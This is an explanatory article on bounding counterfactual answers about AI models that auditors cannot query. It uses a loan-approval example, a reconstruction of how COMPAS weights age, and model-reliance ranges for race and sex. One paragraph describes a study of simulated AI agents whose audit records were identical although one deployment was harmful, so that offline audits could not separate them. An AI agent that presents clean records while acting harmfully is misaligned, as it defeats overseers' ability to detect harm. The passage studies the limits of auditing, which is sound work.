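# Bounding Counterfactual Answers About AI Models That Cannot Be Queried

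## What an auditor can and cannot know without querying the model

Banks use machine-learning models to approve loans, courts use them to score defendants, tax authorities use them to pick returns for examination, and office workers use them to write text. Auditors often ask what a model would have output if some stated fact had been different, for example if the applicant had earned more or the defendant had been ten years older. This is called a counterfactual query. An auditor can answer it by entering the altered facts and looking at the result, but this requires query access, the ability to submit chosen inputs to a model and see its outputs. Auditors often don't have query access, because the owner may refuse it or may have switched the model off years ago. They then have only a file of past inputs and outputs, perhaps some documentation, and what the owner says about the model.

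Evidence like this usually rules out some answers but seldom determines a single one. Partial identification is the study of which answers the evidence rules out. Charles Manski, an econometrician at Northwestern University, has developed it since about 1990, mainly for questions about people, such as how a medical treatment affects survival. It yields a range that contains every value compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. Before computing a range, the auditor has to settle which question is being asked, because one English sentence can express three different questions.

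### Three questions in one sentence

The question "Would the model have approved this applicant with a higher income?" can be read in several ways. In the narrow reading, only the income field changes and every other input stays the same. In the more natural reading, the applicant's circumstances change. Someone who earned more would probably also have had larger savings, smaller debts and perhaps another address, and the application form would have recorded those differences too. If the model draws its output at random, as a language model does when it picks each word at random with some words more likely than others, a third reading is what the model would have output on the altered input with the same random numbers.

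Part of the confusion arises because two research communities use "counterfactual" differently. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares its use in explainable AI, the study of why models produce the outputs they do, with its use in causal inference, the study of what interventions do in the world. The paper's hiring example for explainable AI is a CV that would have moved from "rejected" to "invited" had it mentioned Python. Its example for causal inference is whether race affects the chance of an interview. Changing a line in the CV can show whether mentioning Python matters but not whether race does, since a person's race may have shaped much else on the page.

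An auditor who can query a model can test an input change by resubmitting the record with one field altered. If the model is deterministic, a single query gives the exact answer for that applicant. Guarantees about all possible inputs take far more queries. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) includes a proof that an auditor who knows nothing about a yes-or-no model except its replies must query every point of a finite domain before declaring that it never outputs "yes", because the model might still output "yes" at any untested point. Random spot checks give less assurance than they seem to. If 10 of 1,000 possible inputs trigger the bad output and the auditor tests 100 at random, the chance of missing all ten is about 35%.

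To answer a question about a change in the person, an auditor needs an account of how the inputs influence one another, which no number of queries to the model can supply. This account is usually a structural causal model, a set of functions and random background factors that together generate all the variables. The accompanying causal diagram uses arrows to show which variables directly influence which, but not how strongly.

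*Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) gives a simple example. Parental income P influences school funding F, and both influence graduates' starting salary S. In arbitrary units, F equals 2P³ plus noise, and S equals F − P² plus noise. Suppose a model has learned the salary equation perfectly and predicts F − P². For a case with P = 0.5 and F = 0.35, it predicts 0.10. If P rises to 1 and F stays at 0.35, the prediction falls by 0.75 to −0.65. But funding depends on income, so F would change too. At the old income 2P³ is 0.25, so the noise in this case's funding must be 0.10. With the same noise, F is 2.10 at the new income, and the prediction rises by 1.00 to 1.10. An auditor with unlimited queries would still need the funding equation to compute both changes.

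Many audits overlook this. A popular tool is the partial dependence plot, which sets one feature to a series of values in every record, queries the model each time and graphs the average output. Loftus and colleagues prove that such a plot shows only the feature's direct effect, not its effects through other inputs. *Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) explains what this means for audits that use only inputs and outputs. A model that never receives gender as an input will show no dependence on gender, even if it relies on work experience and gender has shaped who gets experience. Averaging can also hide effects, since the line may be nearly flat if age helps one group of applicants and hurts another. The records used to make the plot may themselves be a selected sample.

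The demonstration uses a simulated job market of 2,000 people. Age and gender affect experience, and experience affects the chance of an interview. Age also raises that chance for one gender and lowers it for the other. Both age and gender affect who applies, so 23% of one gender applies and 63% of the other. Applicants are therefore an unrepresentative sample of job seekers, and the plot for a model trained on them differs from the plot for a model trained on everyone.

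Hansen and Loftus conclude by doubting whether any method that uses only inputs and outputs belongs in a black-box audit. That seems too strong when an auditor only wants to know how changing an input changes the model's output, since querying the model answers that question whatever the causal structure of the world. But few people who suspect discrimination are asking only that, and the objection holds for their wider question. As a partial solution when it is unclear which causal model is right, Loftus and colleagues suggest plotting the answers under several candidate models and reporting the range instead of a single answer.

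Queries cannot settle the same-draw question either, but for a different reason. Suppose a model approves at random, 60% of the time on one input and 40% of the time on another. Repeated queries will establish both percentages, but not the share of draws that would yield approval on the first input and rejection on the second, which could be anything from 20% to 60%. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (Ji, Lei and Spector, 2024) points out that even a randomised experiment has this gap, because each subject shows at most one of the two outcomes. An auditor who can rerun the model with the same random seed can observe both outcomes for the same draw.

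### One thousand loan applicants

Without query access, an auditor cannot be certain even of how changing an input would affect the model's decisions. Suppose a lender provides a file of 1,000 applications. The model approved 280 of the 400 applicants in income band A, the higher band, and 240 of the 600 in band B. The auditor cannot determine from these figures exactly what share the model would have approved if all 1,000 applicants had been in band A.

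For the 400 people already in band A, the file contains the answer. For the other 600 it contains what the model output in band B, which is a different thing. Manski published the general treatment of this situation in 1990, and Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, restates it. Write y(A) for the output an applicant would get in band A, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and z for the band the applicant is really in. The average of y(A) over everyone splits into two parts:

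E[y(A)] = E[y(A) | z = A] × P(z = A) + E[y(A) | z ≠ A] × P(z ≠ A)

Here E stands for an average and P for a share of applicants. The file contains three of the four quantities on the right (0.70, 0.40 and 0.60), but not the fourth, the approval rate that band B applicants would have had in band A. That rate must lie between 0 and 1. Substituting those two values shows that the answer lies between 28% and 88%. These are no-assumption bounds because they use only the records and the range of values an output can take. Their width, 60 percentage points, equals the share of applicants whose output in band A is counterfactual.

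Bounds are the lowest and highest answers compatible with the data and the assumptions, and they are sharp if only more data or another assumption could narrow them. To show that bounds are sharp, an auditor finds a possible model that gives each end. The answer would be 28% if the lender's model rejected every band A application without proof of income, and no band B applicant had attached any because they had no reason to. The model would then reject all 600 band B applicants if their band were switched to A. The answer would be 88% if the model rejected only people with a recent default in band A, and everyone with a recent default were among the 120 rejected there. All 600 band B applicants would then get loans if switched to A. Either model would have produced the auditor's file, and the auditor can't tell which one did because each uses an unrecorded input, meaning one that is missing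 from the auditor's data.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption. A modest one is monotonicity, which means that changing a feature in a given direction never moves the output the other way. Here, a higher income band never turns an approval into a rejection. *Monotone Treatment Response* (Manski, 1997) finds the responses consistent with each person's observed outcome and the assumption, then adds them up over the population. The 240 people whom the model approved in band B must also be approved in band A, while the 360 it rejected might go either way. The total number approved in band A therefore lies between 280 + 240 = 520 and 280 + 240 + 360 = 880, which narrows the range to 52% to 88%. These bounds require no assumption about why people are in their income bands.

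Monotonicity raised the lower bound, but lowering the upper bound requires an assumption about the applicants. The auditor could assume that people in band B are on average no better placed than people in band A, so the model would approve at most 70% of band B applicants if they were in band A. The course notes *Manski Bounds* state this assumption formally as monotone treatment selection. Under both assumptions, the answer lies between 52% and 70%. Combining assumptions can narrow the bounds considerably. In *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, Manski and Pepper found that an assumption tying wages to test scores did little to narrow the bounds alone but gave fairly tight bounds once they added the two kinds of monotonicity.

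The strongest commonly used assumption is that the two groups are otherwise alike, so band B applicants would have had the same approval rate in band A as the people already there. The unknown rate is then 0.70, and the answer is exactly 70%. This is called point identification because the data and assumptions together allow only one answer. In partial identification, they allow a range of answers that is narrower than the full range of conceivable ones.

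The 70% answer could be wrong because of confounding, where an unrecorded factor influences both the feature being changed and the output. Suppose the model ignores income and approves anyone with low debt. 280 people in band A and 240 in band B have low debt, but the auditor's copy of the file has no debt column. Moving everyone's income field to band A would then change nothing, and the true answer would be 52%. (Debt would influence income if, say, employers ran credit checks and turned away people who owed a lot.) The auditor's file looks the same whether the answer is 52% or 70%. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) makes the general point that without prior information, the data can never refute the hypothesis that the groups are alike, because one can always fill in the missing outcomes so that it comes true.

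People usually want to compare the two bands, and that comparison is even less certain. If everyone had been in band B, the no-assumption range would be 24% to 64%, so the effect of moving everyone from B to A lies between −36 and +64 percentage points. Manski shows that, for outcomes of this kind, the interval from the records alone always has this width, half that of the range conceivable beforehand, and always includes zero. Without assumptions, the auditor therefore cannot tell whether a higher income band helps. The 30-point gap in the file, 70% against 40%, measures the effect only if the groups are alike.

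Assumptions of likeness also require overlap, which means that the records contain cases like the one in question. Suppose 100 of the band B applicants are self-employed and nobody in band A is. The auditor may be willing to assume that employed people in the two bands are alike, and so give the other 500 a 70% approval rate, but the file has no self-employed people in band A to supply a rate for the 100. If their outcomes are left open, the answer is 63% to 73%. An analyst can always fit a curve and extend it over the gap. Manski warns that if a model of the data fails outside the range of the records, the failure cannot be detected from those records, so two analysts whose curves agree wherever there are data can disagree indefinitely about the rest.

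### Why more records do not help

A larger file with the same proportions would not narrow these ranges, because each added applicant in band B adds another unobserved output. Suppose the lender hands over 10,000 applications, with 2,800 approvals among 4,000 applicants in band A and 2,400 among 6,000 in band B. The no-assumption bounds are now 2,800 and 8,800 approvals, which is still 28% to 88%. Monotonicity gives 5,200 to 8,800, or 52% to 88%.

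Unlike the bounds, a confidence interval shrinks as the sample grows, because it expresses the error that comes from looking at a random sample instead of the whole population. If the 1,000 applications are a random sample of all the lender's applications, the 70% approval rate in band A has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way at the conventional 95% level. With ten times as many records, the margin falls to about 1.4 points. The lower and upper bounds have margins of error that also shrink with more records, but the bounds themselves stay near 28% and 88%, so the gap between them remains.

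| Assumption | Approved if all were in band A, from 1,000 records (95% margin, in points) | From 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% (±2.8) to 88% (±2.0) | 28% (±0.9) to 88% (±0.6) |
| Monotonicity | 52% (±3.1) to 88% (±2.0) | 52% (±1.0) to 88% (±0.6) |
| Monotonicity, and band B applicants no better placed | 52% (±3.1) to 70% (±4.5) | 52% (±1.0) to 70% (±1.4) |
| Groups otherwise alike | 70% (±4.5) | 70% (±1.4) |

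The bottom row is the most worrying because its margin appears to show how wrong the 70% could be but covers only sampling error. If the model actually decides based on debt, the right answer is 52%, and a larger file will make the auditor more confident in the 70%.

Econometricians have separated statistical inference from identification since Koopmans formalised the distinction in 1949. Statistical inference deals with the uncertainty left by a finite sample, and identification with the uncertainty that would remain in an infinite one. Manski writes that larger samples make existing inferences more precise, but new kinds of inference require new knowledge or a different way of collecting data.

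*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) shows an extreme form of this distinction in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. It uses 272 pairs of simulated deployments. Both members of a pair gave the auditor byte-for-byte identical records through 50 rounds of updates, but one was safe after deployment and the other harmful. Nine different offline decision rules therefore made the same choice for both. The paper proves that if a rule declines to decide with probability r, it errs with probability at least (1 − r)/2 in one of the two cases. A rule that abstains a fifth of the time is thus wrong at least 40% of the time in one of them. When the auditor could instead collect fresh outcomes after deployment, up to 20,000 per case, a simple monitor distinguished safe from harmful in every pair by the study's own criterion. The experiment shows that a different kind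 of record can separate cases that 50 rounds of the original kind could not. However, the pairs are artificial, and the experiment doesn't show how often real audits face such pairs.

Other audits now face the same problem. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) is for auditors who cannot rerun a model's training to test whether it leaks personal data. It replaces the usual randomised experiment with an observational study and reports lower bounds on the leakage. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers cases where past decisions determine which outcomes are observed, as when a lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan. The accuracy of even a fixed, fully known algorithm is then only partially identified.

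### Choosing how much to assume

The four rows of the table give four answers to the same question from the same file, and the file gives no basis for choosing between them. The more an analyst assumes to reach a conclusion, the less believable the conclusion becomes. Manski named this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility in 2003 and used the name again in 2026. It is more a caution than a law, since it offers no way to measure credibility. An analyst following it would start with what the data show under no assumptions, then add the assumptions that most people would grant and report what each one adds to the conclusion.

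Many researchers dislike the result. The statistician William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but Cochran later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful. Manski reports that many economists still think research is worthwhile only if it produces a single number. He says researchers assume more than they can defend because journals and the public reward firm conclusions. A regulator can't decide whether to fine a lender from a range of 28% to 88%. But that range does refute an owner's claim that 95% of applicants would have qualified on a higher income, without relying on any premise the owner could dispute.

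An auditor of models has one advantage over an economist who studies people. Someone wrote or trained the lending model, so its documentation may bear directly on an assumption, whereas nobody has the formula for how a patient responds to a drug. If a points table never gives a higher income band fewer points than a lower one, and the pass mark is fixed, then monotonicity holds when only the income input changes. This doesn't establish monotonicity for a change in the person's actual income, because people who earn more may also ask for larger loans, and the table may count that against them. Nor can any document about the model establish that applicants in the two bands are otherwise alike, since that is a fact about the applicants.

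## Reconstructing how COMPAS uses age from its published scores

Courts and jails in the United States use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The company equivant, formerly Northpointe, owns it. Defendants answer part of a long questionnaire, and staff fill in the rest from official records. The software uses the answers to compute several scores, including a general score for the risk of any new offence and a violent score for the risk of a violent one. Each begins as a raw score, which can take any value. The software then compares it with the scores of a local population and reports a whole number from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk.

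Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret, and Eric Loomis challenged that secrecy after a Wisconsin judge sentenced him partly on the basis of a COMPAS report that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. According to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016), Loomis argued that defendants cannot dispute the accuracy of a score whose method is secret, and that using gender in the score violates due process. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously ruled against him. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing within certain limits, although, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), its developer had said he did not design it for that purpose. The court also ordered warnings in every pre-sentence report that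 contains a COMPAS score, including one that the owner has invoked its proprietary rights to avoid disclosing how the factors are weighted.

The ruling left defendants with no way to check a score. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, found a wrong entry on his COMPAS form after a parole board turned him down. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. He needed to know what the score would have been with the correct entry, but only the formula's owner and its customers could run that counterfactual query.

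### ProPublica's finding on race

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, used Florida's open-records laws to get COMPAS scores from the sheriff of Broward County for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to public criminal records. The reporters then published the data, which became a standard test set for research on fairness in machine learning.

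The best-known result is that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. A second result, about how the score works, comes from a logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) that ProPublica fitted to 6,172 defendants. The regression related a medium or high general score to race, sex, age, number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. With the other factors held equal, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. The coefficients imply that a white man between 25 and 45 with a felony charge, no priors and no later offence had an 18% chance of such a score, compared with 26% for a Black man of the same description. ProPublica's accompanying article, *Machine Bias*,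 said the test had "isolated the effect of race".

That phrase suggests a counterfactual in which a different race would have given the same defendant a different score. Northpointe's published equation for the violent score has no term for race, so if that equation is accurate, an input change to race alone would not affect the score. But the score could still depend on answers that tend to differ by race, such as how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above the minimum wage. ProPublica had none of those answers, so they are unrecorded inputs, and its regression could attribute their influence to any recorded factor correlated with them, including race.

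It could also misattribute the influence of age, because ProPublica sorted defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and treated everyone within a band alike. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) criticised this analysis. An early version of the paper said ProPublica had assumed that the score was linear in age, which the final version corrects to say that ProPublica used bands. The objection still holds, because bands also fit poorly if the score falls steadily with every year of age.

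### The lowest score at each age

To find out how the score varies with age, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, started from the equation in Northpointe's guide for practitioners. The equation gives the violent raw score as a weighted sum of five quantities. Two are the defendant's age and age at first arrest, both with minus signs. The other three are subscales for history of violence, vocation and education, and history of noncompliance, all with plus signs. The guide does not give the weights or explain how each subscale combines several questionnaire answers.

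Regressing the score on age would be misleading, because younger defendants may differ from older ones in their answers about work or drugs, and a regression without those answers would mix that difference into the estimated effect of age. Rudin and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at the lowest scores instead of average scores.

Suppose that the raw score is an age term plus other terms that are never negative, and that three 30-year-olds have raw scores of −0.4, −1.1 and −1.8. The age term at 30 cannot be higher than −1.8, because the third defendant's other terms would then have to be negative. It could be lower. If it were −2.5, the other terms would add at least 0.7 points to each defendant's score. The lowest score at each age is therefore an upper bound on the age term, no matter how closely the missing answers correlate with age.

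Upper bounds alone cannot show what a change of age would do. The true age terms at 25 and 35 could each lie any distance below their bounds, so the difference between them could be almost anything. To turn the bounds into a curve, Rudin and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. The raw score is a sum of separate terms, one for each input (age, age at first arrest and each subscale).
2. Apart from the two age terms, no term is ever negative.
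3. At any given age, the lowest score goes to people whose first arrest came at that age and whose subscale terms are all zero.
4. For most ages, the data include at least one person whose first arrest came at their current age and who has the lowest possible risk on every subscale.

They call the first three Model Assumptions and the last the Data Assumption. The Data Assumption is a form of overlap because it requires the file to contain the one kind of person whose score reveals the age term. If all four hold, the lowest score seen at an age is also the lowest score the formula can produce at that age, and the upper bound becomes an equality.

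Rudin and colleagues first drew smooth curves along the lower edges of the plots of raw score against age. They discarded points more than 0.05 below these curves, fewer than ten for each score, reasoning that the recorded ages were probably wrong. They then kept only people whose first arrest came at their current age and who had no known points on any subscale. Finally, they fitted linear splines, which are straight segments joined end to end, to the data for the remaining people, 100 for the general score and 92 for the violent score.

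| Score | Ages | Fitted lower edge, in raw points |
|---|---|---|
| General | up to 33.27 | −0.056 × age − 0.181 |
| General | 33.27 to 49.82 | −0.033 × age − 0.961 |
| General | 49.82 and over | −0.021 × age − 1.534 |
| Violent | up to 21.77 | −0.205 × age + 1.815 |
| Violent | 21.77 to 34.51 | −0.070 × age − 1.114 |
| Violent | 34.51 to 47.91 | −0.040 × age − 2.151 |
| Violent | 47.91 and over | −0.026 × age − 2.865 |

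On the violent score, a year of age at 20 is worth about eight times as much as a year at 50.

An auditor can use this curve to attempt a counterfactual query about age. Suppose a 25-year-old arrested for the first time asks what a 35-year-old with the same subscale answers would have scored. If the older defendant's first arrest also came at 35, the general raw score would be about 0.54 points lower. If the first arrest stays at 25 and only current age changes, the answer is less certain, because people on the lower edge have the same current age and age at first arrest, so the edge shows the combined effect of both. If each term falls with age, as the minus signs in Northpointe's equation imply, the score would drop by between 0 and 0.54 points. Rudin and colleagues treat the whole edge as the effect of current age. They looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and could not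 find one, which makes the upper end of the range more plausible but does not rule out the rest. In either case, the reported score from 1 to 10 might not change, because it depends on where the raw score falls in the local population.

### How much the missing answers could hide

The Data Assumption is the hardest to check, because the file lacks most of the questionnaire. Rudin and colleagues added probation data from the county clerk to ProPublica's records and could then compute the following items:

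| Subscale | Items they could compute | Score that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal Involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
| Substance Abuse | 0 of 10 | General |
| Vocational/Educational | 0 of 12 | Both |
| History of Violence | 8 of 9 | Violent |
| History of Noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violent |

The researchers could check 4 of 26 items for the general score and 11 of 26 for the violent score. At most ages, the data included someone with the lowest possible risk on those items. They argue that the remaining items are probably similar, since most items can take only a few values and the least risky answers are common.

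Indirect evidence also suggests that the people with the lowest scores have no hidden points. At many ages, several people share exactly the same lowest raw score, up to six for the general score and seven for the violent score. People who reached a low score through different mixtures of answers would be unlikely to match exactly. The lower edge is also smooth, so if the people on it had hidden points, the number of points would have to change gradually with age. The file has more young defendants, and a larger group tends to contain more extreme values, which could have distorted the curve. However, limiting each age to 150 people left it almost unchanged.

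Points from unseen answers could still account for some of the curvature. Extending the middle segment of the general curve in both directions gives a straight line that is below the fitted edge by 0.32 points at age 20 and 0.15 at age 60. A formula linear in age would therefore fit the same lowest scores if even the lowest-scoring people at those ages had that many points from unseen answers. The violent score is harder to reconcile with a straight line, because the lowest-scoring 18-year-olds would need about one full point from unseen answers.

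Such a pattern could arise from the Vocational/Educational subscale, which feeds into both scores and covers work and training. If hardly any 18-year-old can get its lowest mark, because few have a settled job, the lower edge is too high at 18 and the curve is too steep. Several teenagers could share a score for that reason, so the problem would not be detectable from the coincidences.

Discarding ten unusual records out of more than 11,000 would barely change an average, but it can change a minimum, which may depend on a single record. If even one discarded age was correct, the true age term at that age lies below the curve. Errors in criminal histories do less harm to this method. When a clerk leaves out a prior offence, the score drops, but the remaining terms still add zero or more, so the score stays at or above the age term. This is useful in Broward County, where some histories look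 incomplete. One man on a list by Rudin and colleagues had 22 arrests and 40 charges but a violent score of 1, the lowest possible. Nobody on that list falls below the age curve.

### What the curve does to the race finding

ProPublica's regression puts ages 25 to 45 in one band, so it treats the median Black defendant in the Broward data, who was 27 at assessment, as the same age as the median white defendant, who was 33. On the general curve, a 27-year-old gets 0.34 more raw points than a 33-year-old for age alone. The regression has to attribute those points to something else, and it can attribute them to race because Black defendants tended to be younger. Rudin and colleagues reproduced ProPublica's large race coefficient on their own version of the data, but they dispute that it reflects anything about race.

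To test this, they subtracted the age curve from each raw score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Including race improved the predictions only slightly. In a linear model of the general score's remainder, it reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 raw points, and three more flexible methods improved by similarly small amounts. The results for the violent score were much the same. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

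The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. About half the defendants in ProPublica's regression sample were Black. If Black defendants scored higher by a fixed amount, and race were unrelated to the other predictors, a fall in error from 0.573 to 0.562 would correspond to a gap of about 0.22 points. That is as much as the curve assigns to a four-year difference in age below 33. A gap of that size could come entirely from answers about work or drugs, or from errors in the criminal histories, so it doesn't prove ProPublica right either. But a small gain in accuracy can still accompany a difference that a defendant would care about.

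The reconstruction therefore undermines ProPublica's evidence that race matters to COMPAS, but doesn't show that race is irrelevant. ProPublica's coefficient doesn't isolate the effect of race, because the model behind it handled age incorrectly and lacked most of the inputs. But Rudin and colleagues lacked the same inputs, which are the ones most likely to act as proxies for race. After they subtracted the effect of age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of either score. Something else must account for the rest, and they raise the possibility that it is the socioeconomic questions. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici studied how much any model that imitates COMPAS well could rely on race. Working out what would have differed about a defendant of another race is a separate problem that requires a causal diagram.

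The unequal error rates don't show whether COMPAS uses race or socioeconomic answers either, because a score that uses neither can have unequal error rates too if the two groups differ in age and recorded offences. Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Among people who were not rearrested, it flagged Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap for COMPAS is larger, but the paper cites earlier work in which a simple rule using age and prior offences was as unequal as COMPAS.

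### Errors in the Broward data

ProPublica itself reported that misspelt names and wrong birth dates sometimes attached a score to the wrong person's criminal record. Its reporters found this error in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

ProPublica also made an error in its two-year data that went unnoticed for three years. It collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two full years only if COMPAS had scored them by 1 April 2014. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica applied this cutoff only to people who had not reoffended. The two-year file of 7,214 people therefore includes 998 reoffenders whom the cutoff should have excluded, which raises the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorts the share of high-risk defendants who reoffend, but it has little effect on the false positive and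 false negative rates behind ProPublica's headline.

The age curve does not depend on this file. COMPAS assigns its scores before anyone knows who will reoffend, and Rudin and colleagues rebuilt their dataset from the original records, as Barenstein notes. ProPublica's regression is more likely to be affected. Of its 6,172 defendants, 2,809 (45.5%) had reoffended, which is close to the inflated rate. The regression also uses later reoffending as an explanatory factor, although that information did not exist when COMPAS computed the score.

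### The owner's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe wrote a reply in the journal that published the reconstruction, saying that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken a "clearly informal description" of the violent score for a complete technical one. They said that the guide was for practitioners and that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond its scope. The response, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), objects that the informal description was an equation. It suggests that the real formula may transform age with a secret function, such as a linear spline, before weighting it.

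Jackson and Mendoza's reply supports the reconstruction more than it undermines it on whether the score is linear in age. They did not defend linearity, and their mention of transformations makes little sense if the formula uses plain age. This is better evidence against linearity than the lower edge alone, because it does not rely on the Data Assumption. It doesn't confirm where the curve bends or how steep it is.

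Their second objection was that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. Rudin and colleagues accepted the point and redid part of the analysis, treating all charges with the same date as one arrest. They plotted what was left of the general score against criminal involvement and found a somewhat clearer lower edge. They now thought cleaner records might reveal how the score uses criminal history. This weakens their earlier claim that the score depends only slightly on criminal history. It also weakens the argument about race, which relied on the same counts. The age curve should be affected less, because it comes from people with no recorded history, and someone with no prior charges usually has no prior arrests either.

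Jackson and Mendoza also questioned a test that seemed to show no effect of age remaining after the curve was subtracted. Rudin and colleagues had predicted the remainder with and without current age and found almost no difference in accuracy. But both versions included age at first arrest, which is closely tied to current age, so the version without current age could have recovered much of the same information. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues replied that they had found no dependence on age at first arrest and that the guide lists no subscale combining it with criminal history. The point about the guide is fair, but Northpointe had just said that the guide was incomplete.

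The last dispute is over the number of inputs. Critics often write that COMPAS uses 137 variables, the number collected by the questionnaire. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* had already rejected this in 2018, stating that most of the 137 are used to assess a defendant's needs, such as treatment or training, and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. Rudin and colleagues conceded that the violent score depends on at most 26 questionnaire items. That is compatible with six inputs, since one subscale can combine a dozen answers. But the published equation for the violent score has only five inputs, and the general score also has five, counting the subscales listed for it. An auditor would have to account for the sixth before assuming that the formula contains nothing else.

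Jackson and Mendoza argued that secrecy was less of a problem than critics thought, because every agency that uses COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues pointed out that the person being scored does not have this access. They also reported that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent, which they welcomed as a big change. It is unclear whether a patent followed, and whether it disclosed the weights and the treatment of age. With those details, anyone could plot the formula's age term beside the fitted spline to see whether they match. Rudin and colleagues could not make that comparison, and they present the spline as a conjecture that only the designers of COMPAS could verify.

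## Bounding how far COMPAS could rely on race and sex

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover part of the COMPAS formula. An auditor can also estimate limits on how much the formula depends on race without recovering it. Many different formulas would reproduce the Broward scores about equally well, and the auditor can search among them for the ones that depend on race the most and the least. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2019) used this idea to estimate a range for how heavily COMPAS relies on race and sex.

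### Measuring reliance by shuffling

The method starts from a single model that the auditor can run. The auditor measures the model's average error, then shuffles one column of the data so that each person gets somebody else's value, and measures the error again. Model reliance is the ratio of the two errors:

MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f)

Here f is the model, e_orig is its expected error on the original data and e_switch is its expected error after the shuffle. Shuffling keeps the overall mix of values but breaks their connection with the outcome. A reliance of 1 means the shuffle leaves the error unchanged, and a reliance of 2 means it doubles the error. A model that gets the direction of a relationship wrong can score below 1, but there is usually another model that fits at least as well and scores exactly 1.

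Nobody outside the company and its customers can shuffle the inputs to COMPAS itself, because that takes query access. An auditor can instead train an imitation, a model that predicts COMPAS scores from the facts on file, and shuffle its inputs. The trouble is that two imitations can fit equally well and rely on different facts. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter. Fisher and colleagues therefore study a Rashomon set, which contains every model in a chosen class F whose error exceeds that of a reference model by no more than a tolerance ε:

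R(ε) = {f in F : e_orig(f) ≤ e_orig(f_ref) + ε}

Model class reliance is the lowest and highest reliance in that set:

MCR(ε) = [min MR(f), max MR(f)], over all f in R(ε)

Suppose a hidden risk score equals A + U, where A is a defendant's number of arrests and U comes from answers the auditor doesn't have. The auditor also has C, the number of convictions, which the score ignores. A and C are standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. U has variance 0.5 and is unrelated to either. An imitation that uses A as its prediction of the score has a mean squared error of 0.5. Shuffling convictions doesn't change that error, so its reliance on convictions is 0.5/0.5, or 1. An imitation that uses 0.5A + 0.5C does almost as well, with an error of 0.55. But shuffling convictions raises its error to 1.00, so its reliance is 1.00/0.55, or 1.82.

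With a tolerance of 10%, both imitations are in the Rashomon set, and the second relies on convictions as much as any linear model in the set. The auditor would follow Fisher and colleagues in raising any lower end below 1 to 1, and would report a range of 1.00 to 1.82. The upper end would be 1.43 with a tolerance of 5% and 2.50 with 20%. The analyst largely sets the width of the range by choosing the tolerance and the class of models, whereas the records fixed the width of the no-assumption bounds in the loan example.

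### The Broward estimates

Fisher and colleagues tried to predict the violent scores of 3,373 Broward defendants whom the data list as African-American or Caucasian. They divided the variables into "admissible" ones (age, number of priors and whether the charge was a felony) and "inadmissible" ones (race and sex). Their imitations of COMPAS were kernel regressions, which predict a person's score from how closely that person resembles each reference defendant. These models can fit curved relationships and let the effect of one variable depend on another.

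The researchers used 500 defendants to define the class, train the reference model and set the tolerance at 10% of the error in cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest). They then used the other 2,873 to measure reliance, and repeated the calculation on random resamples of the records to get 95% intervals.

| Variables | Reliance of the reference model | Error after retraining without them, relative to error with them | Range across well-fitting models | 95% interval for the range |
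|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.87 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Retraining without race and sex slightly reduced the error. This common test of importance compares two different models, and the retrained one may compensate by relying more on a correlated variable. The result therefore doesn't bound how much a single well-fitting model can rely on race and sex. The range does provide a bound, since shuffling race and sex raises the error of any well-fitting model in the chosen class by at most 56%.

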